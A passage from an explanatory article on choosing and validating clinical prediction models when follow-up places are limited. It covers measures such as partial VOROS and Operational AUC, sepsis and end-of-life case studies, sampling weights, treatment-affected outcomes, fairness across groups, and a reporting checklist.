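The highest possible score is 1. Flagging nobody scores 0 as long as w is low enough that a model at the minimum precision does more good than harm. Ratigan and colleagues advise stating uncertainty about the cost ratio itself, because staff can understand it and, unlike the scores, it carries over to populations with a different prevalence.

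For a single value of w, partial VOROS and net benefit rank models the same way within the same limits, because lines of equal cost are also lines of equal net benefit. The equal-cost line through Model A's point meets the left edge of the plot at a TPR of 0.25, and multiplying that by the prevalence gives Model A's net benefit of 0.025. The two measures differ in scale, since Model A has twice Model B's net benefit but 2.6 times its partial VOROS score. Partial VOROS is also harder to interpret, because a share of a triangle means little to a nurse or a patient. When w is uncertain and each measure is averaged over its possible values, the two can rank models differently.

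### Testing partial VOROS as a way to choose models

Ratigan and colleagues tested whether partial VOROS leads to better choices than simpler measures. They used two public databases of hospital records, MIMIC-IV and eICU, to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, given their first 48 hours of data. They compared more than 140 versions of logistic regression, random forest and small neural network models. The researchers used each measure to select a model and thresholds on validation data, then calculated the cost of those choices on separate test data.

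The study compared partial VOROS with three alternatives. Partial AUC and maximum recall included the precision and capacity limits but left out costs, while the original VOROS included only costs. The lenient scenario allowed alerts for up to half of patients and set the cost of missing a death at six to nine times that of a false alarm. The strict scenario allowed alerts for up to a tenth of patients and set that ratio at 20 to 40.

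The costs below are fractions of the worst possible cost, so lower is better. An asterisk means the chosen model violated a precision or capacity limit on the test data.

| Measure used to choose | MIMIC-IV, lenient | MIMIC-IV, strict | eICU, lenient | eICU, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial AUC | 0.303 | 0.538 | 0.336* | 0.707* |
| Maximum recall | 0.302 | 0.538 | 0.336* | 0.707* |
| Original VOROS | 0.261 | 0.640 | 0.319 | 0.772 |
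| Partial VOROS | 0.261 | 0.538 | 0.319 | 0.707* |

Partial VOROS tied for the lowest cost in every column. In the strict scenario it matched partial AUC and maximum recall, and all three selected the same ROC curve. In the lenient scenario its cost was 14% below partial AUC's on MIMIC-IV and 5% below on eICU, but the original VOROS did equally well. Ratigan and colleagues write that partial VOROS beat all three alternatives on MIMIC-IV in this scenario, but in their table it and the original VOROS have the same cost to three decimal places.

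This pattern makes sense because the scenarios differ in how many places are worth filling. In the strict scenario, missing a death is so costly and places are so few that every place is worth filling, so maximising recall is the right aim. In the lenient scenario, a model could flag half of all patients, but flagging anyone with a risk below about 10% to 14% costs more than leaving them alone. Maximising recall still encourages flagging many of these people. Each measure was used to choose both the model and the threshold, so part of the saving may come from better thresholds rather than better models.

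All the selected models met both limits on the validation data and on the MIMIC-IV test data. On the eICU test data, every measure except the original VOROS selected a model that failed to meet a limit in at least one scenario. Partial VOROS did so in the strict scenario, so a hospital that uses it still needs to set its limits with a safety margin.

In each scenario, a simpler measure would have done as well as partial VOROS. This weakens the case for using partial VOROS over realised net benefit, which the test did not include. The main advantage of partial VOROS here is that a hospital didn't have to know in advance whether costs or limits would matter more. The re-analysis of deterioration scores shows that it can also be used to map which score does best under which limits.

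### When people decline, or ask without being flagged

Suppose 60% of the people the clinic flags accept follow-up, and positives and negatives are equally likely to accept. The clinic must then flag 167 people to fill its 100 places. Model A would reach about 27 positives and Model B about 25, so most of Model A's lead disappears. If 50% accepted, the clinic would have to flag 200 people, and Model B would reach slightly more positives than Model A. Model B becomes the better choice when acceptance falls below 53%, because at that rate the clinic has to flag 189 people, the point where the two ROC curves cross.

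Other people may ask for a place without being flagged. Chan and colleagues' Operational AUC covers both possibilities. Let p₀ be the probability that someone who isn't flagged asks for a place, and let Δ be the increase in that probability from flagging them. If there are at least as many requests as places, and the service allocates places at random among those who ask, then

share of positives served = ρ × (p₀ + Δ × TPR)/(p₀ + Δ × q)

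Here ρ is the number of places divided by the number of people scored, and q is the flagged fraction as before. The numerator is the share of positives who ask, and the denominator is the share of all people who ask. Operational AUC is the average of this quantity over the capacities the service expects, with each model using its own best threshold at each capacity.

Finding the best threshold involves two opposing risks. Chan and colleagues illustrate them with 100 people and 20 places, where 60% of flagged people ask for a place and 10% of the others do. The model ranks everyone perfectly, and true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected number of positives served follows from these assumptions:

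| People flagged | Requests from flagged people | Other requests | Places used | Expected positives served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 9.8 |
| Top 20 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30 | 18 | 7 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Top 40 | 24 | 6 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10 people leaves five places empty. Flagging 20 fills every place, but eight go to people whom the model did not flag and whose average risk is only 0.4. Flagging 30 produces more requests than places, and a larger share of the requests comes from high-risk people. When 40 are flagged, the additional people are at lower risk and take places from higher-risk people. Chan and colleagues call this effect "cannibalisation".

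They prove that, in a large system, the best number to flag is either the number that just fills the places or the number that gives the highest proportion of positives among those who ask, whichever is larger. In this example the numbers are 20 and about 29, and a service that flagged only enough people to fill its places would lose just 0.2 of a positive. The loss is larger when places are scarcer or unprompted requests are more common.

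With the same two probabilities and random allocation, the clinic's best plan with Model A is still to flag the top 100 people. This produces 150 requests, 30 of them from positives, and the clinic serves 20 of those 30. With Model B, the best plan is to flag 380 people, and the clinic serves about 17 positives. Model A's lead shrinks from ten positives to fewer than three. Much of the benefit of either model is lost because the clinic allocates places without looking at the scores again, so it would be better for nurses to rank the people who ask, if they can.

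When nobody asks for a place without being flagged, the best plan is to fill all the places. Operational AUC then equals the acceptance rate multiplied by the average recall over the flagged fractions that the service will use. If those fractions are spread evenly from zero to one, operational AUC ranks models in the same order as full AUC.

### The sepsis simulation

In Chan and colleagues' sepsis study, a model the researchers trained with the machine-learning method XGBoost had a lower AUC than the commercial Epic score but identified more cases when the physician assistant could make only 10 to 30 checks per shift. Operational AUC reflects this reversal. Both models predicted the onset of sepsis within eight hours, the length of a shift. The records covered 85,160 patient encounters.

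The researchers simulated each shift by drawing patients at random from test data. They varied the number of checks from 10 to 100 and averaged the number of cases identified over 8,000 repetitions. For capacities spread evenly from 10 to 30 checks, the XGBoost model's Operational AUC was 0.39, compared with 0.34 for the Epic score. Both values look high as shares of sepsis cases served, given the paper's TPR of 0.66 for flagging the top 20% of patients, so the difference between the two values is more informative than either value alone.

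The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice of model. Flagging the top 20% or 40% of patients, regardless of capacity, missed up to 40% of the cases that the best threshold would have identified. A hospital could therefore gain more by adjusting the threshold of its existing score than by replacing the score.

The patient records are real, but the checks and their results are simulated. The researchers consulted a clinical collaborator to set the number of patients per shift and the probabilities of a check. The reversal may depend heavily on the assumption that a patient without an alert has a 10% chance of a check. In a shift of 200 patients, this implies about 20 unprompted checks, enough to use up all the assistant's time at the lower capacities. The best thresholds are therefore very strict, and when checks are scarcest they produce alerts for only about 9 patients with XGBoost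 and 16 with the Epic score. If there were no unprompted checks and alerts still led to a check 60% of the time, filling 10 to 30 places would require alerts for 17 to 50 patients. The XGBoost model's lead might shrink or disappear at these more lenient thresholds.

Chan and colleagues also let the assistant prioritize patients with higher scores. Their rule for setting the threshold still worked well, except when capacity was very low. That test compared thresholds within each model, so it doesn't show whether the XGBoost model would keep its lead.

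### Refusals, delays and early discharge

A service can lose much of a model's benefit after flagging the right people. *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2021) estimated these losses for a planned programme at Stanford Hospital. A model would identify patients likely to die within a year, and doctors would offer them advance care planning, a conversation to record what care they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

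The study used 178 admissions that a palliative-care nurse had reviewed without seeing the model's output. For 29% of them, the nurse would not have been surprised if the patient died within a year, and the researchers counted these patients as suitable for the conversation. The model's AUC against this judgement was 0.86.

Jung and colleagues valued the conversations using a trial of palliative-care consultations. In inflation-adjusted dollars, a consultation saved $8,472 for a suitable patient and wasted $3,324 for an unsuitable one. These figures give a w of 3,324/8,472, or 0.39, and a risk threshold of 28%. Savings are a poor substitute for the programme's purpose, which is to give patients the care they want, so they expressed their results as shares of the best case, in which every suitable patient the model flagged completed the conversation.

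They simulated 5,000 days with an average of 9.4 admissions each. Jung and colleagues first reported these results in a 2020 preprint:

| Obstacle | Share of best-case benefit |
|---|---|
| 30% of suitable patients refuse | Just under 75% |
| One conversation a day | Just under 50% |
| Five conversations a day | Almost 100% |
| Conversations take two days to complete, on average | About 75% |
| Conversations take four days, on average | 62.5% |
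| Three a day, 10% refusals and two days to complete | About 65% |
| The same, with half of the missed patients reached after discharge | 76% |
| The same, with all of the missed patients reached after discharge | 90.5% |

Delay matters because 57% of patients stayed in hospital for three days or less. An outpatient service that reached half of the missed patients was worth more than one extra inpatient conversation a day, whatever the starting capacity. For such a hospital, capacity is only one limit, and increasing it may not be the best way to spend money.

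The figures for daily capacity need some caution because the simulation limited only the number of suitable patients who could have a conversation, so unsuitable patients never competed with them for the doctors' time. In practice, a doctor with time for one conversation a day would spend some days on false positives. The loss from low capacity would then also depend on how well the model ranked patients, which is what a comparison of models needs to measure.

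The study also shows how sensitive w can be to cost estimates. Jung and colleagues tested their results by varying the total cost of care for each of the four outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives) by 10% in either direction. Because w depends on differences between these totals, which are much smaller than the totals themselves, changes of 10% can move w anywhere from 0.04 to 3.1. At the lower end, the clinic should fill all 100 places with either model, and at the upper end it should flag nobody. The clinic would do better to directly estimate the benefit of following up a positive and the harm of following up a negative.

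## Checking whether the evaluation data match the planned use

Every count for Models A and B so far comes from last year's 1,000 people. The counts are a guide to next year only if the clinic sees similar people, learns their outcomes in the same way and acts on the scores as the evaluation assumed. Some models in Ratigan and colleagues' experiments failed to meet their precision limit even on new records from the same source, so more caution is needed when the match is poorer. The checks below start with the faults that are easiest to correct.

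### Prevalence and sampling

Suppose a second clinic also has 1,000 people and 100 places, but a prevalence of 2% instead of 10%. If the ROC curves stay the same, Model A's top band will contain 40% of the 20 positives and 6.7% of the 980 negatives, or 8 positives and 65 negatives. The remaining 27 places go to people in the lower band, who add about a third of a positive on average.

| With 100 places | A, 10% prevalence | A, 2% prevalence | B, 10% prevalence | B, 2% prevalence |
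|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives found | 40 | 8.3 | 30 | 6.7 |
| Precision | 40% | 8.3% | 30% | 6.7% |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| FPR | 0.067 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.095 |

Model A is still ahead, but by fewer than two positives. An FPR range ending at 0.079 suited the first clinic but would leave places unfilled at the second. The two curves now cross where 165 people are flagged, down from 189. More importantly, precision is now only 11% in Model A's top band and 7% in Model B's. If four false positives do as much harm as one true positive does good, the second clinic should flag nobody with either model, which the ROC curves would not show.

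Redoing the arithmetic with the new site's prevalence solves the problem only if the curves are the same there, and often they aren't. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. At that rate, going from 10% to 2% prevalence would lower Model A's FPR in the top band from 0.067 to between 0.027 and 0.059. Test performance can also vary with the mix of patients. For an exercise test for heart disease, the TPR was 3.8 times the FPR in people with high systolic blood pressure and 17 times in people with lower pressure.

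The second clinic can partly check whether the curves hold before it knows any outcomes, by counting the people who score in each model's top band. If the curves hold, about 73 of its 1,000 people will be in Model A's top band and 82 in Model B's. Very different counts would mean that the curves or the prevalence estimate is wrong. Matching counts are reassuring but only weak evidence, because errors among positives and negatives can cancel out.

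Prevalence in the data can also be artificial. When a predictor is expensive to measure, researchers may measure it in all the positives but only some of the negatives. Suppose the clinic's data held all 100 positives and a random 90 of the 900 negatives. The ROC curves would be the same on average, but the top 100 names would include about 63 positives with Model A and 73 with Model B, so an analyst comparing those counts would wrongly choose Model B. To correct for the sampling, the analyst should give each negative a weight of ten and each positive a weight of one, then go down each model's list until the weights add up to 100. This again gives 40 positives with Model A and 30 with Model B.

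In general, a person's weight is one divided by their probability of being in the sample. Working out this probability is harder in a nested case-control study, where researchers pick comparison subjects (controls) for each case from the people still under observation when that case occurs. Someone with long follow-up has more chances of selection. If the researchers pick m controls per case, and n people, including the case, are under observation at the time, then

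probability of selection = 1 − product of [1 − m/(n − 1)]

where the product runs over every case for which the person was eligible. Because selection now depends on follow-up time, TPR and FPR need the weights as well as precision does.

In *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of weighting on the measured performance of BOADICEA, a breast cancer model. Their full cohort had 4,377 women, of whom 163 developed breast cancer within ten years, and they repeatedly drew samples of 163 cases and 163 controls. The C-index, a version of AUC for outcomes that occur over time, was 0.65 in the full cohort, 0.61 in the samples without weights and 0.65 in the samples with weights.

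Omitting the weights also distorted comparisons between models. Adding genetic information raised the C-index by 10 percentage points in the full cohort but by only 7 in unweighted samples and by 4 when the researchers had matched controls to cases on their other risk factors. Weighting restored the 10-point gain in both designs.

However, weights can't replace missing information at the top of the ranking. In the clinic's sample of 190, only six negatives are in Model A's top band, and one more or fewer would change the estimated number of false positives by ten. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues likewise found that their estimates of net benefit became much less certain at high risk thresholds. They advise resampling cases together with their matched controls to calculate confidence intervals.

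If a case-control study is not part of a known cohort, the weights have to come from outside the study. Ten Haaf and Steyerberg (2016), in *Methods for individualized assessment of absolute risk in case-control studies*, discuss a lung cancer model whose developers weighted their controls by age and sex using population data for Montreal. Without weights like these, researchers can't use the study to estimate how many people a clinic would flag or what the model's precision would be.

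### Outcomes that follow-up has already prevented

Suppose that, without follow-up, Model A's list would contain 40 positives and Model B's would contain 30, with 20 of them on both lists. Last year, the clinic used an old score that happened to pick the same 100 people as Model A, and following them up prevented half of their outcomes. The records therefore show 20 positives on Model A's list. They also show 20 on Model B's, because follow-up prevented 10 of the 20 shared outcomes. The models look equal in these records because the nurses had already followed up everyone on Model A's list.

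The usual symptom is that a model seems to overestimate risk, as Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*. If the overestimate is concentrated among people above the old score's cut-off, past follow-up is a likely cause. Excluding everyone who had follow-up would not solve the problem here, because it would remove Model A's whole top band. Weighting by the chance of follow-up would not work either, because it requires some similar people who had no follow-up.

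A change of model can create the same problem. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, hospitals first used Epic's original sepsis model to trigger alerts, then switched to version 2 and ran the original silently. Only one model could influence care in each period. Its alerts might have prevented some cases, which would make it look less accurate, or prompted tests that led clinicians to record more cases, which would make it look more accurate.

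A randomised trial of the follow-up programme offers a way out, because the people assigned to no follow-up are a fair sample of everyone. Using only them wastes half the data or more. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, worked out what goes wrong if an analyst calculates AUC separately in the two groups and averages the results in proportion to their size:

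true AUC − averaged AUC = αδ − βσ

α = tτ(1 − μ₀ − μ₁) / [μ₁(1 − μ₁)]

β = t / [μ₁(1 − μ₁)]

Here t is the share of people assigned to follow-up, μ₀ and μ₁ are the outcome rates without and with it, and τ = μ₁ − μ₀ is its average effect, which is negative if follow-up prevents outcomes. The term δ is the model's true AUC minus 0.5, and σ is the covariance between a person's percentile on the model's score and the effect of follow-up on that person's risk.

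The size of the error depends mostly on whose risk follow-up reduces. If follow-up halved everyone's risk, Model A's AUC in the follow-up group would be 0.658 instead of 0.667. If it halved risk only in Model A's top band, the AUC would be 0.582. With half the people in each group, the averaged AUC would be too low by 0.004 in the first case and by 0.043 in the second.

The average ranks the wrong model first when that model's lead is smaller than β times the amount by which its σ exceeds the other model's. When a programme works, τ is negative, so the model with the higher σ is the one that gives lower scores to the people who benefit. The average is therefore biased against the model that ranks those people highest.

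Chen and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the follow-up group so that it resembles a group without follow-up. They do so in two ways and average the results:

1. Estimate each person's risk without follow-up from the control group. Someone in the follow-up group with an estimated risk of 30% then counts as 0.3 of a positive and 0.7 of a negative, whatever happened to them.
2. Keep the outcomes that occurred, but add back the ones that follow-up probably prevented. If it lowered a person's risk by an estimated 10 percentage points, that person counts as an extra 0.1 of a positive.

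They then combine this AUC with the one from the control group. In a trial of phone calls to 1,518 patients discharged from a Michigan hospital, they tested whether an Epic readmission model had a higher AUC than the LACE score. For an 80% chance of a significant result, they needed a trial of more than 1,000 patients using the control group alone, but only 200 using the reweighted estimate. This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because an estimate biased towards Epic would also reach significance with fewer patients, and they needed only about 500 with the uncorrected average.

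Better evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' data on 15,806 urinary infections, where laboratory tests had shown whether each infection resisted both of two antibiotics. They could therefore hide one result at random and still know what it was. With samples of up to 1,000, reweighting ranked models more accurately than using the control group alone, while the uncorrected average did worse. The method relies on good estimates of individual risks and effects, which are hard to get from a small trial. Chen and colleagues say it extends to other classification measures, but they tested it only on AUC.

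Without a trial, analysts have to assume how well treatment works. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) adapts a method that estimates when people who started statins would have had a heart attack or stroke without them, and applies the usual measures to those estimated times. Either way, the clinic needs to know who had follow-up and when. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a review of cardiovascular studies, found that reports often gave too little detail to judge the effect of treatment, and recommends recording treatment at the start of the study and during it.

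### Outcomes recorded only for some people

Past follow-up can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose follow-up prevents nothing, but the clinic learns someone's outcome only by testing them, and last year it tested only the people in Model A's top band. The records then contain 40 positives. Model A finds all of them, so its recall appears perfect, while Model B finds only the 20 that are on both lists. Model A's actual lead of 40 to 30 appears as 40 to 20.

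In some settings, nobody can learn the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who survived a cardiac arrest long enough to reach hospital. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another fatal complication had occurred, so nobody knows whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

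Models with similar AUCs on the other 1,068 patients gave quite different probabilities for these 1,429. When the researchers trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes. The experts' estimates are opinions and could be wrong in the same direction as the original decisions, so Shen and colleagues report results for the two groups separately. Someone choosing between models with equal AUCs would at least want to see how much their predictions differ for the patients the AUC leaves out.

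When the missing outcomes belong to people whom staff could have tested but didn't, weighting may help. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, consider a hospital that wants to know a model's error rate for its own patients but has outcomes only from another hospital, and only for the patients tested there. Each known outcome gets two weights. One is the inverse of that patient's chance of a test. The other is how much more common such patients are at the new hospital. Four assumptions make this valid:

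- Among patients with the same recorded features, those who had the test are no more likely to have the outcome than those who didn't.
- Patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of a test.
- The new hospital has no kinds of patient that were almost absent from the old one.

The full method adds a model of the expected error, so that mistakes in the weights have less effect. In tests with real eICU patients and simulated outcomes, it had the least bias at the three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original one. Correcting only for the missing tests, or only for the change of patients, could give misleading answers. But every method became more biased as an unrecorded factor more strongly influenced both the decision to test and the outcome. Doctors' bedside impressions could easily be such a factor, and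 the data can't rule this out.

The method calculates an error for each person and then averages the errors. A count of the positives above a fixed cut-off can be handled this way, but AUC and partial AUC are calculated from pairs of people, so they would need a different version of the method.

Weighting can't help if the old rule meant that nobody below the cut-off was tested. The clinic can prevent this by testing a random sample of the people it doesn't flag. If it tested 100 of the other 900, each would represent nine people, and the clinic would have at least a rough estimate of how many positives it was missing.

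### People with many scores

If a hospital system scores the same patient every hour, an evaluator has to decide what to count, and that choice can change the apparent precision and the workload severalfold.

Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, compared three ways of counting for the Advanced Alert Monitor. This system estimates every hour whether a hospital patient will deteriorate within the next 12 hours. With alerts at a risk of 4%, the results were:

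| What counts as one alert | Alerts | Alerts that preceded a deterioration | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hourly score above the threshold | 406,987 | 28,879 | 7.1% |
| A score above the threshold four hours after admission | 12,591 | 904 | 7.2% |
| The first score above the threshold in each stay | 61,753 | 8,351 | 13.5% |

Counting every hourly score treats the later alerts as if nobody had responded to the first. A response would change the patient's condition and therefore all the later scores. The count at four hours is valid only for a hospital that checks the scores once, at that time. Schuler and colleagues recommend counting first alerts, because this count correctly estimates how many patients will trigger an alert and gives an upper limit on the number of outcomes that responding could prevent.

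The number of outcomes preceded by an alert is an upper limit on how many the alerts can help prevent, and the number actually prevented can be much lower. In one simulation, treatment lowered the outcome rate but could come too late. At a risk threshold of 0.2, 702 first alerts preceded an outcome, and a simulated trial prevented 606 outcomes. At a threshold of 0.4, 348 first alerts preceded an outcome, and the trial prevented 74. Raising the threshold halved the true positives but reduced the number of prevented outcomes by almost nine-tenths, presumably because the stricter alerts came too late. A comparison of two alert systems should therefore include how long before the outcome each one fires.

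AUC also depends on whether the unit of evaluation is the patient or the individual prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 of Epic's sepsis model both ways in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The AUC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 using every score. Precision was 14.5% by the first method and 4% by the second. A patient's highest score is known only in hindsight, so the first method evaluates a decision that nobody could make at the bedside. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* reports that another common approach uses the score a fixed number of hours before sepsis begins. That score can also be identified only in hindsight.

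Some predictions also arrive after clinicians have begun to act. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* repeated its analysis using only scores from before certain orders. Stopping at the first order for blood cultures and antibiotics made little or no difference to AUC. For one definition of sepsis, stopping at the first lactic acid test lowered AUC to 0.75 but raised the area under the precision-recall curve to 0.38. A change in the share of positives could explain why the two moved in opposite directions.

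The evaluation should count whatever uses up a follow-up place. If the clinic scored its 1,000 people every month and flagged the top 10% of scores, it would have 1,200 alerts a year for 100 places, and many of the alerts would be for the same people. If a person can have only one follow-up a year, a month-by-month replay of the records should remove each person from the list after their follow-up.

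### Nearly equal models

Two models that find about the same number of positives on one dataset can perform differently on slightly different data. Zhang and colleagues propose testing this by adding noise to the validation data. They shift each numerical feature by a small random amount, occasionally switch a category, and leave the outcomes unchanged. They then score every model on 100 altered copies and choose the one with the highest 25th-percentile score, so a model has to do well even on unfavourable copies.

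The noise test was compared with ordinary validation on two cancer datasets, with 100 patients for each choice of model and capacity to follow up 10% of people. On the cervical cancer data, the noise test led to the better model 18 times in 30, ordinary validation did so 8 times, and the two tied 4 times. On the breast cancer data, the counts were 13, 5 and 7. However, these results use the noise level that gave the largest advantage on the test data, which a clinic couldn't know beforehand. That level was 0.01 for one dataset and 0.3 for the other, with each feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

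The gains were smaller in simulations where the right answer was known. With 50 people per dataset and groups that were hard to separate, the noise test, even at its best noise level, found the right pair of predictors 42 to 65 more times in 5,000 attempts than ordinary validation did, or about once more per hundred attempts.

The test might still serve as a tie-breaker if the clinic sets the noise from known measurement error, such as the variation between repeated blood pressure readings. The clinic could then also count how many of the 100 flagged people change from copy to copy. This noise imitates careless measurement rather than a new population, so passing the test does not show whether the faults described above are present.

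### Groups that share the same places

When one cut-off applies to everyone, groups compete for the same places. Suppose the clinic's list has two groups of 500 people, X and Y, with 50 positives each, and a model ranks 70 people from X and 30 from Y in its top 100.

| | Places, X | Positives found, X | Places, Y | Positives found, Y | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 70 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
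| Equal places | 50 | 24 | 50 | 14 | 38 |

With one cut-off, recall is 60% in group X and 20% in group Y. Giving each group 50 places narrows the gap, with recall of 48% and 28%, but finds two fewer positives overall. The clinic can decide whether to accept that trade-off only if the evaluation reports recall and the number of places for each group. These estimates are rough because each group has only 50 positives. The 95% interval around 20% runs from about 9% to 31%.

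Other fairness measures can fail to detect the problem. Liu and colleagues try to equalise cross-group rankings among the highest scores, but those rankings could already be equal here even though the model misses 40 of group Y's 50 positives. Their adjustment changes scores only in the disadvantaged group, yet because the list has 100 places, each person it adds displaces someone else.

Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*. Instead of dividing people into groups, they calculate an AUC for each individual from the people most like them. Each pair of a positive and a negative gets a weight equal to the product of their similarities to that individual:

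localised AUC = total weight of correctly ordered pairs / total weight of all pairs

Similarity is (1 − d)¹⁵, where d is the average difference across all features, each scaled from 0 to 1. Someone who differs by 0.1 on average gets a similarity of 0.21, and someone who differs by 0.3 gets less than 0.005.

Like partial AUC, this measure uses only some of the pairs, but it selects them by people's characteristics rather than their rank. It can suggest that a model ranks elderly smokers poorly, but it can't show how many of them will be among the 100 people the clinic flags, since most of the pairs may lie far below the cut-off. It also gives little information about how the model ranks one group against another. A model could rank people perfectly within X and within Y and still flag almost only people from X. Low values also need careful interpretation, because very similar people tend to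 have similar risks and even an excellent model can't separate them well.

### Risk and benefit

A model scores better on all the measures so far if it finds more of the people who will have the outcome. But the clinic wants to prevent outcomes, and the people at highest risk may be too ill for follow-up to help. Schuler and colleagues imagine two models with the same sensitivity, each finding 100 positives and missing 100. The first finds patients who can't be helped, so only the second, which finds patients who would respond, is useful.

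If follow-up prevents the same share of outcomes in everyone, the model that finds more positives always prevents more outcomes. If that share is half, for example, follow-up prevents 20 outcomes among Model A's 40 positives and 15 among Model B's 30. But suppose Model A relies on a laboratory result that becomes extreme only in advanced disease, so that follow-up helps a quarter of its positives and half of Model B's. Follow-up then prevents 10 outcomes with Model A and 15 with Model B. With these counts, Model B prevents more outcomes whenever the share of its positives helped by follow-up is more than four-thirds of Model A's share.

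Recall, AUC and partial AUC would be the same in both situations. Net benefit would also be the same if the clinic used one value of w for both models, because a single w assumes that every true positive is worth the same. Records of people who had no follow-up can't be used to distinguish the two situations either, because they contain no information about what follow-up does.

Only data on follow-up itself can help, ideally from a trial. Schuler and colleagues describe a trial that randomises which model triggers the intervention. People on both models' lists, or on neither, would get the same care whichever model the clinic chose, so a clinic with few resources could randomise follow-up only among people on exactly one list. Even that would require many patients. If a trial isn't feasible, the nurses can at least review a sample of the positives that only one model flagged and judge how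 many they could have helped.

### What to report

A report of the comparison should state:

- who the models scored and when, and whether one alert means a score, a person or an episode
- how many positives and negatives the data contain, how the researchers sampled them, any weights, and the prevalence expected in use
- the follow-up capacity and operating range, the main measure, and whether the clinic fixed them before seeing results
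- how many positives both models found at that capacity and how many each found alone, with an interval for the difference
- what follow-up people had already received, who decided on it, and whose outcomes are missing
- places and recall for each important group
- how many models, ranges and settings the researchers tried, and whether they tested the chosen model on separate data
- any evidence that follow-up helps the people each model flags
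- the full ROC curves, so that a site with a different capacity or prevalence can redo the calculation
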